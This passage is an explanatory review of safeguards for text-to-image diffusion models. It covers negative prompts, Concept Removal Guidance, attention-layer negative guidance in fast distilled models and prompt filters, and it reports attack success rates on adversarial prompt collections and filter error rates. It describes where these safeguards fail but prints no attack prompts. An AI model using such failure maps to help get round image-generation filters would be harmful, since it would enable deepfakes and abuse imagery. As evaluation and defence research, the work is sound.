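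Safe Latent Diffusion did badly against prompts designed to defeat it. Its Medium preset, which had halved the share of flagged images on I2P, gave no protection, and even the Max preset let through most of the attacks. A safeguard that works well on accidental images can evidently be nearly useless against deliberate attacks.

Small differences in the Ring-A-Bell column mean little because the collection has 95 nudity prompts. A rate of 1.1 percent is one image, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent. Choi and colleagues also tested two other versions of the collection. The fixed negative prompt let through 21 and 17 percent, while Concept Removal Guidance let through 2 percent in both.

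### Other models, another sampler and violence

Choi and colleagues repeated the nudity test on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.

| Model and safeguard | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, none | 74.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | – |
| XL, SAFREE | 43.7 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 55.1 |
| XL, fixed negative prompt | 20.5 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 44.8 |
| XL, dynamic negative guidance | 14.6 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 50.3 |
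| XL, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 44.8 |
| 3, none | 67.5 | 54.2 | 48.6 | – |
| 3, SAFREE | 24.5 | 31.7 | 13.1 | 37.1 |
| 3, fixed negative prompt | 13.9 | 20.4 | 9.0 | 35.8 |
| 3, dynamic negative guidance | 13.2 | 18.3 | 2.4 | 34.1 |
| 3, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 35.5 |

The fixed negative prompt did better on these models than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, except on UnlearnAtk with Stable Diffusion 3. But fewer attacks worked on these models even without protection. Concept Removal Guidance was still the safest or tied for safest. Its FID scores were almost identical to those of the fixed negative prompt, so it no longer preserved harmless pictures better.

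The attack success rate also depends on the sampler, the rule that turns each prediction into the next grid. The main tests used one that adds a little fresh noise at every step. When Choi and colleagues switched Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a sampler that adds none, the fixed negative prompt's rate fell from 34 to 30 percent on P4D and from 18 to 14 percent on UnlearnAtk, but rose from 45 to 60 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Concept Removal Guidance's rate fell on all three, to 2, 5 and 10 percent. A rate measured with one sampler may therefore not hold for another, and users routinely change samplers, often for speed.

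Violence was much harder to suppress. The negative prompt named blood, weapons and wounds, and Q16 classified the images. Attack success on three versions of Ring-A-Bell fell only from 99 to 76 percent, 96 to 63 percent, and 97 to 74 percent. Dynamic negative guidance reduced it to between 35 and 40 percent, and Concept Removal Guidance to between 25 and 30 percent.

### What a stronger push costs

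These tests used the fixed negative prompt at only one strength. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) tested three strengths on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the formula with a separate negative term. The last column gives the CLIP score for images of harmless scenes.

| Strength of the negative term | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnAtk | CLIP score |
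|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.7 | 0.312 |
| 7.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 0.313 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.296 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.277 |

A fixed negative prompt can stop nearly all of these attacks if it is applied strongly enough, but harmless pictures then match their prompts less closely. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a children's image service, but probably not for an illustrator.

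At ordinary strength, negative prompts do modest damage to harmless images. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced STG, also tested a negative prompt against nudity on 3,000 harmless captions. FID rose from 23.2 to 24.8, and the CLIP score fell from 32.0 to 31.0. The much higher FID of 51.7 that Choi and colleagues report is therefore mostly due to the images being different rather than worse.

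Chang and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by writing the negative prompt during generation. At 10 of the 50 steps, a second model checks a rough preview of the finished image and identifies any unsafe content. If it finds none, nothing is subtracted, and a harmless picture comes out almost unchanged. At a strength of 20, this method let through 1 percent of the attacks in Ring-A-Bell, 11 percent in P4D and 9 percent in UnlearnAtk, and the CLIP score stayed at 0.311. At the same strength, the fixed negative prompt was safer on two of the three collections. The second model also slowed generation to about 30 seconds per image, compared with 12 for the fixed negative prompt and 8 without a negative prompt.

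### How Concept Removal Guidance works

Negative guidance of fixed strength is too weak when an image is almost certainly unsafe and too strong when it is almost certainly safe. Earlier methods already vary the strength. Safe Latent Diffusion turns guidance on or off using what *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls a simple comparison of noise predictions, while dynamic negative guidance tracks the probability that the image is unsafe throughout generation. Choi and colleagues argue that this probability is hard to estimate for open-ended text because "everything except nudity" isn't a well-defined alternative.

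Their method uses a score instead. At each step, the network makes the usual predictions for the user's prompt and an empty prompt, and a third for the negative prompt. The software then works out

presence = |e(positive) − e(empty)|² − |e(positive) − e(negative)|²

where the bars stand for the distance between two predictions. The score is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt lies closer to the unwanted concept than to the empty prompt.

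In the beach example, the prompt's prediction was (1.0, 0.6), the empty prompt's was (0.1, 0.2) and the umbrella's was (0.2, 0.9). The squared distance from the prompt's prediction is 0.97 to the empty prompt's and 0.73 to the umbrella's. The score is the difference, 0.24, so the image will probably contain an umbrella. Without its umbrella part, the prompt's prediction would be (1.0, 0), and the score would drop to −0.60. An ordinary negative prompt would be applied with the same strength in both cases.

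The software combines the current score with an average of the scores from earlier steps. The current score gets extra weight because it also serves as a forecast of the finished image. If the total is above a threshold, the software finds the smallest change to the prediction that would bring the total back to the threshold, then applies about 1.8 times that change as a safety margin. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction alone.

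With a threshold of zero and no earlier steps, the smallest sufficient change in the beach example moves the prediction from (1.0, 0.6) to about (0.98, 0.43), which is equally far from the predictions for the empty prompt and the umbrella. The safety margin lowers the umbrella part further, to 0.30, and leaves the beach part at 0.96.

The forecast matters a great deal. When Choi and colleagues cut its weight to an eighth, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16 to 39 percent. The threshold sets the balance between safety and unwanted changes:

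| Threshold | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 52.1 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 42.5 |
| 30 (used in the main test) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| 45 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 21.4 | 31.2 |

At a threshold of 0, the method alters harmless pictures about as much as a fixed negative prompt does, but it is far safer.

The third prediction makes generation slower. An image from Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 4.8 seconds, compared with 3.2 for both the unprotected model and the fixed negative prompt. (The equal times suggest that the negative prompt in this test took the place of the empty one, as in most users' software, although the paper writes it as a separate term.)

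The main table slightly understates how well dynamic negative guidance can work, which Choi and colleagues reimplemented with a different approximation. At a stronger setting, it let through only 8 percent on MMA-Diffusion, half the rate of Concept Removal Guidance in the main test. But Concept Removal Guidance also reached 8 percent when the researchers raised its safety margin, and it altered harmless images less, with an FID of 40 against 57.

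### Choosing the words

All of these methods need someone to name the unwanted content in advance, and the choice of words can matter more than the choice of method. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested Safe Latent Diffusion with different word lists on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the percentage of harmful images.

| Harm named in the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
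|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All categories together | 48.8 | 13.6 |

For sexual prompts, a negative prompt naming only sexual content nearly eliminated harmful images, but one listing every category of harm lowered their share only from 67.2 to 48.8 percent. Each category pushes the image in a different direction, and the pushes partly cancel out when the software combines them. Naming only hate slightly increased the number of harmful images from the sexual prompts.

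This may help explain why Safe Latent Diffusion performed so poorly in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Its standard list covers 20 subjects, while their negative prompt listed only nudity and sexual acts. Any service that pastes a long list of forbidden subjects into the negative prompt may have the same problem.

Xiang and colleagues propose choosing one category at each step. The software makes a separate prediction for every category, finds the one whose direction is closest to that of the user's prompt, and pushes only against that one. Added to Safe Latent Diffusion, this cut the share of harmful images from 12.7 to 10.2 percent on I2P, and from 25.2 to 9.8 percent on a set of prompts written to test video generators. Harmless images did not get worse. When GPT-4o instead chose a category once, before generation, the share fell to 12.3 percent on the video prompts but rose from 15.7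 to 20.1 percent on a third set, compared with Safe Latent Diffusion alone.

Concept Removal Guidance has the same weakness. When its list named only nudity, the violence rate was still 87 to 91 percent. A version with separate lists for nudity and violence lowered that rate to between 22 and 26 percent and let through 5 to 21 percent of the nudity attacks. This version took twice as long as the unprotected model and altered harmless images more than the nudity-only version did.

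The word list in the main test also had an advantage, because Choi and colleagues chose its words by checking which ones matched images generated from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, two of the collections they then used for testing. With eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok instead, the attack success rate against Concept Removal Guidance rose from 3 to 5 percent on P4D and from 16 to 27 percent on MMA-Diffusion. The rate for the fixed negative prompt hardly changed. Concept Removal Guidance still performed much better, but 27 percent is probably a fairer estimate of how often new attacks like MMA-Diffusion would succeed against it.

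### Deciding when to intervene

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes an add-on for existing safeguards. At each step, it compares the directions of the unsafe content and the rest of the user's request. It can apply the full correction, leave out the part of it that would damage harmless content, or make no extra correction. Its effect gradually fades during roughly the last quarter of the run. The researchers fixed its settings on separate data before the tests, which avoids the problem with the word list.

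The study compares it with Safety-Guided Flow, another 2026 add-on, which steers images away from unsafe examples. The figures are attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 |
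| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 |

The add-on took only 0.16 seconds more per image than SAFREE alone. The gains were smaller on CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm. There, the average share of inappropriate images fell from 17.0 to 13.1 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent with SAFREE.

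The rates in this table don't exactly match those of Choi and colleagues because the two groups used different selections of prompts. On MMA-Diffusion, where the two groups' results for Safe Latent Diffusion nearly agree, Concept Removal Guidance and Decoupled Safety Control both let through about 16 or 17 percent. These results don't establish that either method is better.

Methods like these are also designed for many denoising steps. Safety-Guided Flow normally acts only in the first fifth of the run, so it doesn't act at all in a four-step model, as *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out.

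### When a classifier is the judge

Most of the nudity figures are based on NudeNet's classifications. To check these, *Decoupled Safety Control* had five doctoral students label 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images for each of four set-ups, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Set-up | Unsafe according to NudeNet | Unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion with Safety-Guided Flow | 29.7% | 44.1% |
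| Safe Latent Diffusion with Decoupled Safety Control | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 42.3% | 47.9% |
| SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control | 16.7% | 13.1% |

Human reviewers confirmed that the newer add-on was safer in both pairs. But the NudeNet classifier understated one set-up's failures by 14 points and slightly overstated those of two others, so its errors don't necessarily cancel out when two methods are compared. A gap of five or ten points between safeguards could come from these errors.

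The risk is greater when a method uses the classifier to steer image generation. STG adjusts the encoded prompt to lower NudeNet's score, and its main nudity test also used NudeNet to count unsafe images. Such a method may remove only the content that NudeNet detects. The STG paper also reports results from a second classifier as a check.

### Abuse and likeness are harder to name

Nudity is unusually easy to target because it is visible, it has many common names, and a classifier can look for exposed body parts. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* attributes a trained safeguard's weaker performance on violence to the more varied forms violence takes. The paper's own method, STG, cut violent images on FLUX from 89 to 30 percent, but only at a setting that changed the pictures considerably.

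Keeping out the likeness of a real person is harder still. Choi and colleagues tried to stop Stable Diffusion XL from drawing two famous film actors, using 20 prompts for each, and used two AI models to check whether the actor was recognisable. The models recognised the first actor in 90 and 95 percent of the images without a safeguard, and in 60 and 70 percent with a fixed negative prompt. With the negative prompt, they recognised the second actor in 50 and 75 percent. Concept Removal Guidance worked much better, with rates of 0 and 25 percent for the first actor and 10 and 25 percent for the second. These figures are rough, because the two models' rates for the same images differed by up to 25 percentage points.

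Negative prompts are also more likely to block images of film stars than of private people, because the model was trained on many captioned pictures of film stars and links their names to their faces. It has no such link for a private person's name. Someone who wants a fake image of a classmate supplies the face with a photograph or an adapter, and no word in a negative prompt corresponds to that face.

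A service that forbids all nudity can block a sexual deepfake without recognising the person in it, but one that allows adult content has to tell a fictional adult from a real person or a child. I2P and CoPro each have a category for sexual content but none for non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, so a low rate of unsafe images on them is weak evidence about either.

### Accidental images and determined users

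The evidence suggests that negative prompts work fairly well for the default user. I2P consists of real prompts, almost none of them openly toxic, and a negative prompt at least halved the number of flagged images. The remaining risk still adds up over many images. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that someone who generates ten images for each of 25 I2P prompts on the unprotected model should expect at least one batch to be 96 percent inappropriate. With the Max preset, the estimate for the worst batch falls to 60 percent. False alarms inflate both figures.

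The adversarial collections better represent a determined user of a hosted service, but they probably understate what such a user can do. The prompts already existed when Choi and colleagues tested Concept Removal Guidance, so nobody had searched for prompts that defeat this particular method. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. An attacker also needs only one working prompt, which others can copy.

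A determined user with a local copy of the model can leave out any safeguard that acts during generation, so the relevant rates for that user are those in the rows with no safeguard.

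## Do negative prompts work in newer, faster models?

A negative prompt normally works by subtracting a second prediction at each denoising step, but many newer open-weight models make only one prediction per step. Users can write "without a bathtub" in the main prompt instead, but that usually fails and can add a bathtub that would not otherwise have appeared. Three recent methods do the subtraction inside the network. The best of them removes most bathtubs, but there is little evidence on whether these methods remove unsafe content.

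### Why fast models drop the second prediction

Guidance roughly doubles the computation because the model makes a second prediction at each step. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, timed one step of a FLUX model at 487 milliseconds without guidance and 975 with it. To make a model faster, developers can reduce the number of steps, remove the second prediction, or do both. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large normally runs 28 steps with guidance, or 56 passes through the network. Its distilled version, Turbo, can make an image in four steps.

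*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) explains that two early Black Forest Labs models, FLUX-dev and FLUX-schnell, avoid the second prediction in different ways. FLUX-dev, which the company distilled from a closed model called FLUX Pro, takes the guidance scale as an extra input and approximates the guided prediction in one pass per step, with 50 steps by default. FLUX-schnell needs four steps or fewer. It has no guidance scale to set, because training fixed a certain amount of guidance into its weights.

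Both models learned to produce the result of the guidance formula directly. They no longer make a separate prediction for the empty prompt, so a negative prompt has nothing to replace.

A user can still run the network a second time with the negative prompt and subtract the result. On FLUX-dev this removes many objects, but it takes twice as long and makes the pictures worse. On few-step models it tends to ruin the image. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) tried it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four steps, using a prompt for a Canadian winter landscape and "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the trees came out badly oversaturated.

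Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the steps. Guidance relies on the two predictions describing similar pictures, which is roughly true when the image changes a little at a time. In a few-step model, a single step changes the image so much that the two prompts lead to very different pictures, so subtracting one from the other can leave traces of both.

Distillation also changes what the software would subtract. Ziv and Sharif added noise to real photographs and compared each model's prediction for "nudity" with its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For FLUX-dev and FLUX-schnell the similarity was 0.07, although FLUX-schnell may have been distilled from a different model. Ziv and Sharif were studying concept erasure,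 but negative guidance relies on the same difference.

### Which models accept a negative prompt

Support for negative prompts depends on the version as well as the model. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large use ordinary guidance and accept negative prompts, while the faster versions, SDXL-Lightning and 3.5 Large Turbo, normally run without guidance. Among newer models, Qwen-Image accepts a negative prompt, and Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Z-Image with one in *Signed Rectified Flow*, using their own guidance rule. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes in a base and a distilled version, so users have to check each one separately.

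A model that accepts a negative prompt may not follow it. Guo and Du used ChatGPT to write 200 difficult pairs of prompts, in which the negative prompt often names an essential part of the main object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. With these prompts, Qwen-Image left out the unwanted item in only 19 percent of its images.

### Writing "without" in the prompt

FLUX-dev often draws a bathtub when the prompt says only "a bathroom". Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 200 such cases and tested adding "without" and the object's name to the prompt. This made the object appear more often. The share of images free of it fell from 14.4 to 3.9 percent on FLUX-dev and from 24.5 to 4.1 percent on FLUX-schnell. Written negation also did poorly on Guo and Du's harder prompts, where Qwen-Image's success rate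 was 10 percent, about half its rate with a negative prompt.

The text encoder may be part of the explanation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP pictures with four possible descriptions each. On one collection of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the right answer named something in the picture. When the right answer said that something was absent, it chose correctly only 3 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. CLIP-type models often gave "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector, and a version seven times larger did no better. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so the training data contains few examples of negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7 percent of training captions contain one.

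A better encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, and its accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. They tested eleven set-ups, including FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, and nine did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, accuracy fell from 85 percent on prompts such as "a red cup" to 31 percent on prompts such as "a non-red cup", which still required the image to show a cup. Of all failed statements, 41.5 percent failed because the image showed what the prompt ruled out.

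Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, asked people to check images from FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image-2512. The negated content was still visible in 87.3 percent of them. But the models rarely reversed the meaning of a prompt. The content appeared with the negated prompt and not with the positive one in only 3 of 600 cases.

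This is consistent with Ko and colleagues' result, because they compared "without a bathtub" with a prompt that didn't mention bathtubs. Naming an object makes it more likely to appear, and the word "without" does little to counteract that. A service that added "without nudity" to every prompt could therefore produce more nudity, although these studies tested only harmless content.

### Subtracting inside the attention layers

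The three new methods apply the negative prompt in the attention layers, where each part of the image collects information from the tokens that match it. Later layers turn the combined information into a single prediction, so the software doesn't have to subtract one finished prediction from another.

Let Z⁺ be what the layer produces with the user's prompt and Z⁻ what it produces with the negative prompt. Normalized Attention Guidance, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts with

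Z⁺ + φ × (Z⁺ − Z⁻)

where φ sets the strength. This is the ordinary guidance rule with a scale of 1 + φ, applied earlier in the process. To keep the result within the range the network can handle, the software limits its size and then blends it with Z⁺.

In the beach example, suppose Z⁺ is (1.0, 0.6) and Z⁻ is (0.2, 0.9), where the first number stands for the beach and the second for the umbrella. With φ = 4, the formula gives (4.2, −0.6). Ignoring signs, these numbers add up to 4.8, three times the total for Z⁺. If the limit is twice the total for Z⁺, the software shrinks the result to (2.8, −0.4). Averaging this with Z⁺ gives (1.9, 0.1), which has a strong beach part and almost no umbrella.

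Chen and colleagues mainly measured picture quality, using "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt. People preferred the resulting FLUX-schnell images to the originals, both for how they looked and for how well they matched the prompt. The method made each step 87 percent slower on FLUX, nearly as much as ordinary guidance does, but only 13 percent slower on another model, SANA.

Value Sign Flip, Guo and Du's method, puts the tokens of the positive and negative prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the information from the negative prompt. Guo and Du compare this to noise-cancelling headphones. Unlike an ordinary negative prompt, the method corrects each part of the image according to how strongly that part matches the negative prompt. If the negative prompt is "umbrella", a part that is starting to look like an umbrella gets a strong correction, while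 a patch of sand gets little.

On Guo and Du's 200 difficult pairs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo left out the unwanted item 19.5 percent of the time without negative guidance. Value Sign Flip raised this to 42 percent at a mild setting and 54.5 percent at a strong one. A strengthened version of Normalized Attention Guidance reached 32 percent, and ordinary guidance on a slower 28-step model reached 30 percent. An AI model judged these images, while people checked only ten of the prompts and also ranked Value Sign Flip first.

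Ko and colleagues' Orthogonal Negative Guidance removes only the part of the negative signal that is at right angles to the wanted one:

new output = Z⁺ − α × [Z⁻ − proj(Z⁻)]

Here Z⁺ and Z⁻ contain only the information the image takes from the text, and α sets the strength. proj(Z⁻) is the part of Z⁻ that lies along Z⁺. Removing it from the bracket preserves what the two prompts have in common.

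In the beach example, proj(Z⁻) is about (0.54, 0.33), which leaves (−0.34, 0.57) to subtract. At a strength of 4, Ko and colleagues' setting for FLUX-dev, the new output is (2.38, −1.69). Subtracting all of Z⁻ at that strength would give (0.2, −3.0), and most of the beach would be gone. When Ko and colleagues subtracted the whole signal while generating real images, the pictures also degraded, turning to noise before the unwanted object disappeared.

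The method also calculates the negative and positive signals from the same unfinished picture, so the two line up. When Ko and colleagues gave the negative prompt a separate picture, one image had a handbag-shaped distortion where the handbag should have been removed.

### Two hundred everyday cases

Ko and colleagues compared the methods on the same 200 cases they had used to test "without". Half came from ideas generated by GPT-4o and half from captions of ordinary photographs. They kept a case only if FLUX-dev drew the object in at least two of four images when the prompt didn't mention it. Typical examples are balloons at a birthday party, a chair at a desk and a stethoscope on a doctor.

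An AI model judged whether the object was absent and rated image quality from 1 to 5. On a sample of 120 images, its judgments about absence matched people's 91 percent of the time. The table also includes Qwen-Image-Edit, the most successful of three editing models tested on removing the object from a finished picture.

| Method | FLUX-dev: object absent | FLUX-dev: quality | FLUX-schnell: object absent | FLUX-schnell: quality | Seconds per image, FLUX-dev |
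|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 14.4% | 4.73 | 24.5% | 4.48 | 26 |
| Ordinary guidance | 71.1% | 3.91 | 31.4% | 2.46 | 50 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 66.6% | 4.66 | 58.3% | 4.45 | 45 |
| Value Sign Flip | 41.0% | 3.90 | 26.6% | 4.16 | 29 |
| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 86.9% | 4.63 | 85.3% | 4.39 | 47 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.72 | 71.6% | 4.55 | 154 |

Orthogonal Negative Guidance removed the most objects on both FLUX-dev and the four-step FLUX-schnell, with little loss of image quality. Ordinary guidance did reasonably well on FLUX-dev, except in image quality, but failed on FLUX-schnell.

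Value Sign Flip did much worse than Normalized Attention Guidance in this test, although it had clearly done better in Guo and Du's. The two tests used different models, settings and prompts, and in each, the researchers' own method ranked first among the methods for open-weight models. Independent tests might give a different ranking.

Ko and colleagues also showed images from five methods to 111 people, who selected every image, if any, that matched the prompt and lacked the unwanted object. They selected the new method's image 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for Qwen-Image-Edit, 46.2 percent for Normalized Attention Guidance and 36.4 percent for ordinary guidance. Ordinary guidance did much worse here than with the AI judge, probably because people rejected images that lacked the object but no longer matched the prompt.

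### Tests with unsafe prompts

Keeping bathtubs and trees out of images is a weak test of a safeguard, because the prompts in Ko and colleagues' benchmark never ask for the object, whereas someone trying to misuse a model asks for the forbidden content. Chen and colleagues warn that the attention methods could also help with misuse, since finer control over what appears in a picture could make deepfakes more precise.

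Safety tests on fast models have mostly measured how unsafe the models are without a negative prompt. Ziv and Sharif generated five images for each of 1,000 sexual prompts and checked them for nudity with NudeNet.

| Model | Images flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged image in five |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 32.3% | 58.7% |
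| FLUX-dev | 25.6% | 55.7% |
| Four-step model distilled from FLUX-dev | 32.8% | 63.9% |
| FLUX-schnell | 23.5% | 51.9% |

In both pairs with a known original, the distilled model produced more nudity than the original. Ziv and Sharif made the four-step version of FLUX-dev themselves, because Black Forest Labs hasn't said which model it used to train FLUX-schnell. A default user who switches to a faster model may therefore get more nudity and have no ordinary negative prompt to reduce it. Fast models are also easy to attack. Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts succeeded 84.7 percent of the time against the unprotected FLUX-schnell and 72.6 percent of the time against Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

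Liao and colleagues tested a form of negative guidance on Ring-A-Bell with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model but not a few-step one. They trained one adapter on safe images and another on unsafe images, then steered each step towards the first and away from the second. The strength of the steering depended on how likely the image was to be unsafe. The attack success rate fell from 15.2 to 6.3 percent, while scores for harmless images barely changed. These percentages are consistent with 12 and 5 successful attacks out of 79, so the improvement may amount to seven images. The method also requires examples of unsafe images and training, so a user can't reproduce it by typing a negative prompt.

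## How do prompt filters decide what to block?

The simplest prompt filters search for forbidden words, and the slowest use a language model to infer what the user wants. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harmless prompt that is hard for filters to classify correctly. It describes a training simulation in which medical students practise treating gunshot wounds. A filter has to use the whole sentence to tell this prompt from a request for gore.

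### Word lists

A word list blocks every prompt that contains a forbidden term. It takes almost no computing time, the operator can see why it blocked a prompt, and adding a term takes seconds. But it ignores context, so a list with "gunshot" on it would block a request for a medical illustration of a gunshot wound. Some filters match strings of letters instead of whole words, so a ban on "kill" also blocks prompts containing "skillet".

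Blocklists miss anything that isn't on them. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, tested a list of 578 harmful concepts on prompts written by a language model, half of them harmful. The list classified 80.5 percent of prompts correctly when the harmful ones named the concept, but only 54.9 percent when they used a synonym, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A list can look much better on prompts it was written for. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a list made for the paper's 14 risk categories cut the share of prompts that produced a risky image from 79 to 12 percent.

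### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a neural network trained on sentences labelled safe or unsafe. It scores each prompt, and the operator chooses the score above which the filter blocks. A lower threshold blocks more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. In principle, the words "medical students" can offset "gunshot" if the labelled sentences included enough similar cases.

Qi and colleagues compared three commercial services with an open-source classifier. They measured false blocks on ordinary photo captions from Conceptual Captions and COCO, and misses on the sexual prompts in I2P, a collection of real users' prompts.

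| Filter | Conceptual Captions blocked | COCO captions blocked | I2P sexual prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0% | 1.0% | 91% |
| Microsoft Azure | 2.0% | 0.15% | 82% |
| AWS Comprehend | 4.0% | 1.25% | 85% |
| NSFW Text Classifier (open-source) | 29.4% | 35.1% | 25% |

The commercial services rarely blocked a caption but missed most of the I2P prompts. The open-source classifier blocked three quarters of those prompts, but it also blocked about a third of the captions, which would make it unusable on most websites.

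The last column probably makes the filters look worse than they are. Qi and colleagues count all of these I2P prompts as unsafe, but in Schramowski and colleagues' test without a safeguard, classifiers flagged only 35 percent of the images. A filter that blocked all of these prompts would also block many that usually produce acceptable images.

### When almost every prompt is harmless

When harmful prompts are rare, most of a filter's blocks are wrong even if it blocks only 2 percent of harmless prompts. If a service receives 100,000 prompts and 100 are harmful, a filter that catches all 100 also blocks 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its blocks are correct.

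The filter in the example already catches every prompt it should block, so better detection can't fix this. For half of its blocks to be correct, its false-block rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent. A service that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly suspend people who had done nothing wrong.

On a site where 1 prompt in 10 is harmful, the same filter would block 10,000 harmful prompts and 1,800 harmless ones, so 85 percent of its blocks would be correct. Operators therefore need to know roughly how common harmful prompts are on their own service to judge a published false-block rate.

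### Checks on the encoded prompt

The text encoder already turns every prompt into vectors, so a filter can inspect those vectors with little extra computation. Latent Guard does this with a list of concepts that the operator can change at any time. For each concept, a small network picks out the most relevant parts of the prompt and combines them into one vector. If that vector is close enough to the concept's own vector, Latent Guard blocks the prompt.

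Liu and colleagues trained the network on pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". It learned to place the first close to "murder" and the second further away. When its training included the harmless sentences, the filter scored a harmful prompt containing a synonym as riskier than a harmless prompt 91 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without them.

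On the test that the word list failed, Latent Guard classified 86.8 percent of prompts correctly when they named the concept and 82.8 percent when they used a synonym. A language model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.7 and 76.4 percent. Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts not in its training data. On two public collections of prompts, its accuracy fell to 79 and 70 percent, even though the researchers adjusted the threshold for each collection. It still depends heavily on its list of concepts, and with only a tenth of them, its accuracy on the two collections dropped to 55 and 56 percent.

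The check takes about a millisecond with 578 concepts and took 35 milliseconds in the slowest test, compared with 383 for the language model.

Latent Guard would probably block the medical prompt if gunshot wounds were on its list, because it looks for the concept, not the user's purpose. The accuracy figures are little help in judging such cases, because a language model made the harmless test prompts by removing the harmful concept from harmful ones, so few of them use a sensitive word innocently. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) instead compares the encoded prompt with sets of both harmful and harmless concepts, which could help if the harmless set covers medicine.

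SafeGuider scores each prompt with a three-layer network instead of using a list of concepts. The text encoder adds a marker to the end of the prompt, and the vector for that marker contains information from all the other tokens. The network takes only this vector as input and outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the image model.

In tests by Qi and colleagues, SafeGuider wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of the Conceptual Captions and 0.15 percent of the COCO captions, and missed 5.5 percent of the I2P sexual prompts. At a false-block rate of 0.15 percent, it would stop about 150 harmless prompts and 95 harmful ones in the example with 100,000 prompts. None of the classifiers in the table performs nearly as well. GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn the encoded prompt back into readable text, wrongly blocked 73 percent of the Conceptual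 Captions and 48 percent of the COCO captions.

SafeGuider's results may partly reflect the choice of training and test prompts. The harmless prompts in both sets were photo captions, while the harmful training prompts included some in the style of image-generator users, with artists' names and references to art websites. The network may have partly learned to distinguish captions from that style. If so, it would block harmless requests for illustrations more often than it blocked the captions in the test. The medical prompt is one of the researchers' harmless examples, so it has a good chance of passing.

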